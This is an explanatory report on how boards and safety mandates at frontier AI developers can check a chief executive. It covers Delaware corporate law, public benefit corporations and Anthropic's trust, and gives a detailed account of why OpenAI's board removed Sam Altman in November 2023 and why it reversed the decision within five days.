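# Boards and Safety Mandates at Frontier AI Developers: When Directors Can Check a Chief Executive and When They Fail

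## What power does a board have over a chief executive, and what does a safety mandate add?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its chief executive decides from day to day what the company builds and when to release it. The board of directors is a small group with the legal power to overrule or replace the chief executive. In most companies, the board uses this power on behalf of the shareholders. The legal documents of OpenAI and Anthropic also contain a safety mandate, which is a duty or power to put preventing harm ahead of profit or alongside it. Supporters hope that directors with such a mandate will stop a chief executive who wants to go ahead with something dangerous. How much those directors can do depends first on ordinary company law.

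### What a board does

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs those who manage it, unless the company's charter (formally, its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. According to law textbooks such as Open Casebook, shareholders do not run the company they own. They elect directors and vote on a few large matters, and the board decides the rest.

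Directors leave most of the work to the officers they appoint, especially the chief executive, and keep the large decisions for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory page on the state's corporate-law website, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among these decisions. Boards also set the chief executive's pay and approve the budget, and a merger needs their approval. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive by a simple vote, without asking the shareholders or a court.

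Directors can demand reports and documents, but most of them hold other jobs, meet several times a year and learn about the company from the people they supervise. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, even if those reports turn out to be wrong. However, *The Delaware Way* explains that directors must read management's information critically, and that judges look at how much time the directors had, what they read and whether they took outside advice. Directors must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious compliance risks to their attention (the Caremark duty). Even so, a chief executive normally has a large say over what reaches the board and when, so directors may not learn of a reason to use their power to dismiss.

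### Who chooses the directors

A board acts by majority vote, so the people who fill a majority of its seats control it. Titles matter much less, because a chair or "lead independent director" has one vote like any other director, unless the charter gives some directors more.

On a seven-seat board, a founder who is also chief executive might appoint three directors and outside investors another three. If the founder also picks the seventh, and those four directors vote together, no motion to restrain or replace the founder can pass. If the investors pick the seventh, their four directors can appoint a new chief executive at the next meeting.

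Shareholders sometimes limit this effect by contract. *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling on the refinancing of the private company MPower, describes a board of exactly this size. One investment fund, Tilden Park, may appoint four directors, and another, King Street, three. Tilden Park's directors would win every ordinary vote, but MPower needs the written consent of both funds before it hires or fires management employees, takes on debt or changes the size of the board. Requiring consent to change the board's size stops either fund from adding seats to outvote the other.

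Shareholders' voting power need not match their financial stake. A Delaware charter can divide a company's stock into classes, give one class more votes per share than another, and let a class elect its own directors. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or nearly 53 per cent, with a tenth of the equity. Voting power can even go to people with no equity at all. Anthropic created Class T stock so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, could elect and remove directors.

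Whoever can elect a director can usually remove that director too. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason, except on some boards with staggered terms. If the holders of one class of stock elected the director, only they can do so. This protects a director appointed by an outside body from a chief executive who holds many ordinary shares. But a chief executive who personally holds most of the votes can replace directors who are about to dismiss him.

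*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain between start-ups and their investors: venture capital firms accept the risk in return for preferred shares, board seats and a veto over certain acts, and as a group they often end up with most of the votes. When such a company runs short of cash and has to raise money on worse terms, the new investors may insist on a new board that they control. Training frontier models takes enormous sums, so their developers are seldom independent of their funders.

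Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and they exempt such companies from some of their rules on board independence. Under Delaware law, a holder with a third of the votes can count as a controlling stockholder if that person also has managerial authority over the business and the votes and authority together give them as much power as a majority would. A founder who is chief executive and holds 35 per cent may well qualify.

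Independence is the quality outsiders most often look for in a director, but the tests for it are narrower than the word suggests. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no tie to the company that is judged likely to sway their vote. Exchanges, courts and companies each apply their own test. The nearest term in the Delaware Code, "disinterested director", means someone who is not a party to the transaction in question, does not stand to gain from it, and has no relationship with an interested person that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Being nominated or elected by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence that a director fails this test. A controlling founder can therefore choose every member of a board and still have directors who pass. Some of those directors may prove willing to resist the founder, but passing the test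 does not show which ones.

### Whom the directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and its purposes. Those purposes vary by type of organisation.

An ordinary Delaware corporation exists to create long-term value for its stockholders. In *Drakes Landing*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook repeated the established rule that other groups' interests count only as a means to that end. An ordinary board can still refuse to release a dangerous product on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, but it has no such ground if the harm would fall entirely on outsiders and the company would benefit overall.

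A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and since October 2025 so is OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Delaware created the form in 2013. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) points out that no judge there had ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until Cook did on 29 July 2026.

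Cook's case arose because MPower, itself a PBC, had borrowed from its two main investors on terms that would raise their combined stake from about a quarter of the company to about 85 per cent. Other stockholders complained that the committee of directors who approved the deal had not searched hard enough for a better one. When an ordinary corporation sells control, its directors must seek the best price for stockholders, under a doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Cook held that PBC directors cannot have a duty to pursue that aim alone, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests too. He dismissed the claim because it concerned only the stockholders' money, one of the three interests, and alleged nothing about how the committee had treated the other two.

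The first part of this ruling matters when an AI developer is up for sale. Once the board of an ordinary corporation has decided to sell, it must ignore which bidder would be the more responsible owner, whereas a PBC's board may consider this and accept a lower price from a more careful buyer.

A charity has no stockholders. Its directors serve the charitable purpose in its charter, and at many charities they choose their own successors. The state's attorney general represents the people the charity exists to help. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, is a charity. Its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

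Courts rarely second-guess directors, whatever purpose they serve. The main reason in company law is the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest, and they decide in good faith and with due care, a Delaware judge will let the decision stand even if it turns out badly. To prove a lack of due care, a plaintiff has to show gross negligence, which in this setting means something close to recklessness. Judges look harder at sales of control, where they ask whether the directors acted within a range of reasonableness, and at deals in which most of the board has a personal interest, where the directors must generally prove that the deal was entirely fair.

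Directors of a PBC also have a protection of their own when they balance the three interests. The law treats them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook took the last phrase to refer to corporate waste, a test met only if the company received nothing at all for what it gave.

A court would ordinarily apply the most lenient of these standards to a board's decision to release or hold back a model, and to its dismissal of a chief executive. Directors therefore have little to fear from a court whether they halt a profitable release on thin evidence of danger or allow it despite that evidence.

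### The case for a safety mandate, and three ways to write one

Anthropic gave the fullest argument for adding a mandate to the freedom an ordinary board already has when it introduced its trust. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot. Economists call harm to such third parties an externality. The larger the externalities, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic expects the externalities of AI to be unusually large, up to "fundamental threats to humanity", and notes that the law has not caught up with AI as it has with factory pollution, for example.

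Competition makes the problem worse, because a rival may take the lead while a developer delays a model to test it. The developer also bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Anthropic wanted its trust to ensure that the company's leaders have reason to examine future models for catastrophic risks and do not prioritize being first to market above everything else.

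This is a company's argument for its own design, but its premises are ordinary economics and its reasoning is sound. Competition weakens the argument, because a mandate binds only the company that adopts it. Anthropic also argues that it must build frontier models and succeed commercially to do useful safety research and draw competitors into a "race to the top". A director who accepts this can justify voting for nearly any release on safety grounds, so the mandate's effect depends heavily on how tightly the company words it.

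The loosest safety mandate is a purpose that directors must weigh, though nobody tells them how much it should count against revenue. PBC status is a mandate of this kind when the charter's public benefit concerns safety. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. A company can also give up PBC status, and since 2020 it has no longer needed a supermajority of its stockholders to do so, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

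A stricter form of mandate sets a purpose that directors must put first. OpenAI accepted one in October 2025 as one of the conditions of its restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding between the company and the state, requires OpenAI Group's board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues and bars it from considering stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. On its face, this removes the need to balance the mission against other interests, but the rule applies only once someone has classified a decision as a safety or security issue. Directors may disagree, for example, about whether shipping a model two months early is a safety decision or a commercial one.

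The mandate can also be a specific power. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation can require safeguards before a model is released, and can halt the release even where the company's own risk thresholds would have allowed it. Such a power is explicit, so nobody has to infer it from a general duty, and an outsider can later check whether the committee used it. But it covers only the acts it names, so a committee that can block releases doesn't automatically have a say over which models the company trains or who the chief executive is.

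Board committees of this sort are now a common proposal. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board. Six technology companies signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to name an independent board committee that receives reports from internal teams and outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord is voluntary and does not change any company's charter, so it amounts to a safety mandate only where a company writes the committee's powers into its own legal documents.

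Since long before AI, critics of all such arrangements have objected that an owner who loses money will complain and eventually replace the directors, but directors who must serve both stockholders and the public can excuse failing one by pointing to the other, and may end up serving neither. Delaware's PBC statute gives this objection some support, because directors owe no duty to the members of the public whose interests they are supposed to balance, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing. Anthropic concedes that PBC status permits directors to look after the public without making them answerable to it.

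Anthropic responded by giving directors another body to answer to, the trust. Control by a charity is a similar arrangement. Both raise the same question about the trustees or the charity's board, who have no owner above them either. The objection is a good reason to ask who oversees those bodies, but a weaker reason to prefer ordinary stockholder control, because the stockholders of an AI developer gain from the decisions that might harm everyone else.

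### Four conditions for a working check

A board, committee or trust needs four things before it can restrain a chief executive. First, it needs legal authority over the decision in question. A committee of a Delaware board has only the powers that the bylaws or a board resolution give it, and a later board majority can usually revoke powers given by resolution. Second, it needs information early enough and in enough detail to judge the risk for itself. Third, it needs to be independent of the chief executive in fact as well as under the legal definition. Fourth, it needs the means to make its decision hold when the chief executive, the staff or the investors push back.

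To check a chief executive, a board needs power, information and independence, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. A committee with full power to halt a release cannot act on a danger that engineers have reported only to the chief executive. Well-informed directors may keep quiet if the chief executive can remove them or they owe their careers to him. Independent and fully informed trustees can only give their opinions if the charter gives them no vote.

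The fourth condition is that directors who act against a popular chief executive have a successor whom employees, investors and partners will accept, and reasons they can give in public. This condition is the easiest to overlook because no charter lists it. A dismissal is valid once the board votes, but employees can still resign, investors can withhold the next round of money and partners can take their business elsewhere. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, but he was chief executive again five days later.

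## Why did OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman in November 2023?

OpenAI's board had more legal authority over its chief executive than most boards. It governed a charity, so no shareholder could vote the directors out, and Altman had no block of votes to protect him. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed him. They cited his lack of candour, and people have argued ever since about whether the real issue was AI safety.

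### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for frontier research, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit to take investors' money. The company capped investors' profits, with the first investors limited to a hundred times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

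The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the capped-profit company, which put the whole business under the nonprofit's board. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a claim on the profits but no board seat and no vote on the board's members. The directors filled vacancies themselves. When it announced Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

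### Four votes out of six

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so dismissing Altman would have taken five votes. Three members had left by the end of the summer. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, wanted to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, left after word spread that Musk was starting a rival AI developer. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president.

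Nobody replaced them, which left six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Removing Altman required four votes on the six-member board. The three independent directors could not do it alone, but Sutskever gave them the fourth vote, which was enough even if Altman and Brockman both opposed them. On the earlier nine-member board, a majority was five, so the same four would also have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd.

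Sutskever had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025. He had made no plan because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the departures from the board. The date of the removal is therefore poor evidence that anything alarming had just happened in OpenAI's laboratories.

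Brockman was not at the meeting. By his account, which Fan and Nguyen repeat, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew of the decision in advance. The board named her interim chief executive and announced that, after "a deliberative review process", it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day.

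### Where the later evidence comes from

Toner gave some details in a podcast interview in May 2024. Much of the rest came out through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, challenged OpenAI's shift toward profit. The judge dismissed his claims after a three-week trial in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims did not depend on whether the directors had been right to remove Altman, so the ruling does not settle that question.

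Testimony under oath carries more weight than statements on a podcast, since a witness who lies commits a crime. But the questions came from Musk's lawyers, who wanted Altman to look dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers, who wanted the old directors to look careless. Murati and Sutskever also had interests of their own, since both had founded rival AI companies. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him some reason to soften his testimony about Altman.

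### What the directors were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for *The Verge*. She said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

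Zilis, who was still a director at the time of the launch, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She was Musk's witness and has children with him, so her testimony should be read with some caution, but it agrees with Toner's.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody at the company thought the launch needed the board's approval. It does not contradict Toner's account of how she learned of it, and ChatGPT's worldwide success made her complaint harder to dismiss as a quarrel over a minor release.

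The complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund rests on weaker evidence. The fund invests outside money in young AI companies. Toner said in her podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. The company transferred control to someone else in 2024.

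Both accounts can be true. Altman could have owned the fund on paper without profiting from it and still have failed to tell the directors, who would have needed to know to judge for themselves whether he had a conflict of interest. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged Altman for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without disclosing indirect interests, according to The Mendocino Voice. A lawyer's challenge is not evidence, and it does not show that the four directors had this testimony in mind when they voted.

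### The accounts of safety reviews

Some of the allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release and was separate from the board of directors. These allegations are the most relevant to whether the removal was about safety.

The best-documented example of Altman's alleged dishonesty involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department, then under Jason Kwon, had said the model did not need to go through the safety panel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. She had checked with Kwon and found a "misalignment" between the two men, in that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira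 Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati heard Altman's statement herself and then checked it, so this is stronger evidence than most of what the directors had. It still allows an innocent explanation, such as Altman misunderstanding Kwon, and does not show that OpenAI released an unreviewed model. Sutskever had included the episode in the documents he gave the directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati. He had thought at the time that he knew whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel and whether Altman had wanted it to, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know either.

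Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that in an earlier incident Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists this deployment among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman.

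Microsoft ran the test, so the directors' complaint against Altman was about what he told them. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that an employee mentioned the breach to an independent director who was leaving a six-hour board meeting, where neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up. She also reported that Altman told the board the safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features, and that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. This is a journalist's account rather than sworn testimony, but if it is accurate, directors caught a false statement by Altman about a safety review by checking a document.

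Even a complete review would have given the directors limited assurance. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors could not run safety tests themselves and had to rely on the company's account of them.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

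In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published an academic paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. It compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. According to *The New York Times*, Altman complained to colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight and could hurt OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating it. Toner defended the paper as ordinary scholarship.

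Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that he found it a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. Objecting when a director publicly praises a competitor does not by itself show that a chief executive is evading oversight.

The more serious allegation, which Toner made in her podcast interview, is that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to press accounts, he told one director that McCauley wanted Toner gone, though McCauley had not said so. Charles Duhigg reported in *The New Yorker* in December 2023 that, according to a person familiar with Altman's view, Altman admitted handling the effort clumsily but had not tried to manipulate the board.

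The dispute mattered so much because a single appointment could have left the directors who doubted Altman without the votes to remove him. If Toner had left and nobody had replaced her, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had a majority, with three votes out of five. If a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, they would have had only three out of six. This risk gave them a reason to move quickly, but it also gives sceptics a reason to suspect that they acted partly to keep their own seats.

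OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy hinted at another motive when she questioned Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever recalled that one or two days after the removal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and he thought Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once, and he did not know which side had started them. Nothing in his testimony suggests that anyone had planned a merger before the vote, so the talks are weak evidence of a motive for the removal.

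### Sutskever's documents

Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for screenshots, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever testified at trial that he gathered evidence for about a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

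Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo to the three independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

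Much of the memo was about management. In one episode, Altman told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, who had not yet left to found Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither accepted nor refused. Sutskever also described what he saw as retaliation against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback. Many executives avoid firm answers or tell colleagues what they want to hear. Sutskever took a harsher view of Altman's response to Amodei, but a reader could see it as indecision.

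Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Kwon or to several other people he named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He told Eddy he had since learned that first-hand knowledge is important and that second-hand claims should lead to further investigation.

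His admissions weaken the memo as evidence of particular events, but they don't show that its main accusation was false. Murati has since repeated parts of it under oath from her own experience, saying that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). One former director who had voted for the removal spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

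Altman denied the accusations in court. When Molo read them out and asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to DW. Pressed further, he said "I do not think so". He also told the court that he disagreed with what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had said about him.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone, before any formal investigation began. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the removal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives, members of the old board and its advisers. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

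WilmerHale concluded that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the decision did not stem from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The firm also found that the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. This is evidence that the directors were sincere, but they could still have been wrong to believe that Altman had misled them.

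The old directors acted on a shortened timetable, did not warn important stakeholders, made no full inquiry, and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. In sworn testimony, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Few kinds of conduct do, and boards routinely dismiss chief executives whom they could lawfully have kept, so this finding does not settle whether the directors made a reasonable choice. Taylor acknowledged that they had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. The new board nonetheless expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat on the board.

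OpenAI never published the full report. Its summary does not discuss any statement by Altman or indicate whether WilmerHale thought he had lied. In a joint statement at the time, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. Robertson and colleagues report that Zilis said at the trial she was most troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

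This criticism is fair. The two members of the special committee, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and an interest in keeping Altman does not make their conclusions wrong. Companies often withhold such reports to protect legal privilege, but outsiders then can't compare the conclusions with the evidence. The summary is good evidence of the review's scope and of what the new board was willing to endorse, but much weaker evidence about Altman's honesty.

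### Safety, honesty or both?

The four directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Toner testified under oath that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his "resistance of board oversight", rather than any single cause (Fortune, 2026). Her account matches the announcement of 17 November 2023 and WilmerHale's main finding. None of the testimony describes the directors as trying to stop a particular model or slow the company's research.

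At the time, one anonymous source attributed the conflict to a clash of cultures, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercial growth and Sutskever and his allies favouring the nonprofit's mission. Such a clash may have made the directors less patient with Altman, but Sutskever does not fit neatly into a safety faction. His memo was mainly about how Altman treated colleagues and what Altman told them, and Sutskever had sided with Altman over Toner's paper.

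Honesty mattered so much to them partly because of safety. Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman "leading us to AGI", and Sutskever did not want him to have his "finger on the button", according to reporting by Karen Hao quoted in Fortune (2025). Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI, according to 97.9 WEVE. Toner said in her podcast interview that inaccurate information from Altman had made it almost impossible for the board to know how well OpenAI's safety processes were working.

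When the review ended, Taylor, by contrast, called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop (2024). He and Summers later wrote that no AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They are right that the directors were not responding to a dangerous product. But "simply" understates the problem at a company whose board exists to protect the public, because directors who cannot trust reports about safety reviews cannot tell whether a product is dangerous.

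The board therefore removed Altman over his honesty, and it had a safety reason to care about that. The evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed is fairly strong, because several people with first-hand knowledge have sworn to parts of it. The evidence that he deliberately deceived directors about safety is weaker and rests largely on the disputed approvals. The directors could have checked one of those claims before the vote by asking Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever, who brought them the claim, had not asked Kwon.

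## Why was the removal reversed within five days?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to his return late on Tuesday 21 November, after almost the whole staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and much of its money. The directors kept their legal authority over OpenAI throughout, and no court ordered them to take him back.

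### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman resigned within hours of the announcement, and The Information reported that three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, quit the same night. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. He testified in 2026 that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

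Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) wrote that venture capital firms would probably lose confidence in OpenAI without Altman and Brockman, and that their investment could become worthless. Fan and Nguyen cite press reports that the board itself wanted both men back by Saturday. If so, it was not yet willing to accept their terms. The merger talks with Anthropic did not give the board a workable alternative either, and Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

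On Sunday Altman set a deadline for an agreement, and it passed without one. Max Read noted in a newsletter timeline that the reporting did not make clear whom Altman was negotiating with. The directors lacked support from Murati, the interim chief executive, who later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

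Late that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote on Twitter that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have taken the job without its support for selling OpenAI's models. On his first day he also publicly promised to investigate how the directors had handled the dismissal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", PYMNTS reported.

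Early on Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees then wrote to the board that they might resign and join the two men at Microsoft, which "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They would do so unless every director stepped down and Altman and Brockman returned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, who had left OpenAI's board that summer.

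About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Sutskever was among those who signed. Brockman's wife, Anna, had begged him at the office on Sunday to change his mind, and on Monday he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune reported. After he changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still made up three of the four remaining directors and could have kept their seats as long as they liked.

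They settled the following night. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but no seats on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. The parties also agreed to an investigation of the affair.

### Why the board's position was so weak

A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make other employees stay. This mattered more at OpenAI than at most companies because, apart from the models it had already trained, its main asset was the skill of a few hundred researchers and engineers. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so they were free to join one. If everyone who signed the letter had left, OpenAI would have had 23 employees.

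OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres to train its models and run ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed $13 billion, but Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the latest investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing rather than cash. Microsoft could therefore put OpenAI under pressure without ending the partnership. The directors had to plan for the possibility that Microsoft would put its effort into Altman's new group instead.

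In a podcast interview during the crisis, Nadella described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer later interpreted this in court as a claim to control OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed. "We have agency," he said. Under either interpretation, Microsoft could survive OpenAI's collapse, and OpenAI's directors could not count on Microsoft to prevent it.

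OpenAI needed new funding because it spent far more than it earned, and it would have struggled to raise money for expensive training runs if its staff had left. Its investors had no vote on the board, but they could decline to invest again.

The directors had one argument for holding out, that OpenAI's purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to keep a company alive. *The New York Times* reported that when executives warned that the dismissal could destroy OpenAI, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. The employees cited the remark in their letter as proof that the directors were unfit. But it was a defensible reading of a charity's duties, since a board that must preserve the company at all costs cannot credibly threaten to stop it.

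Microsoft's offer greatly weakened this argument. If the staff moved there, they would keep building the same kind of systems, on Microsoft's computers, at a company whose directors had no duty to put humanity first. Dismissing Altman would then have ended the nonprofit's control over the research without slowing the research down. So on Monday even a director who cared only about safety had good reason to settle.

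### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees stood to make a lot of money from a pending share sale. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading an offer to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, compared with about $29 billion when investors bought shares earlier in 2023. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages and likely to close as early as the following month.

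OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so such offers were the main way for staff to turn them into cash. At a valuation of $86 billion, a 0.01 per cent stake was worth $8.6 million on paper. An employee with that stake could have sold part of it in December with Altman in charge, or could have been left with shares in a company that had lost its leaders, its staff and perhaps its largest backer.

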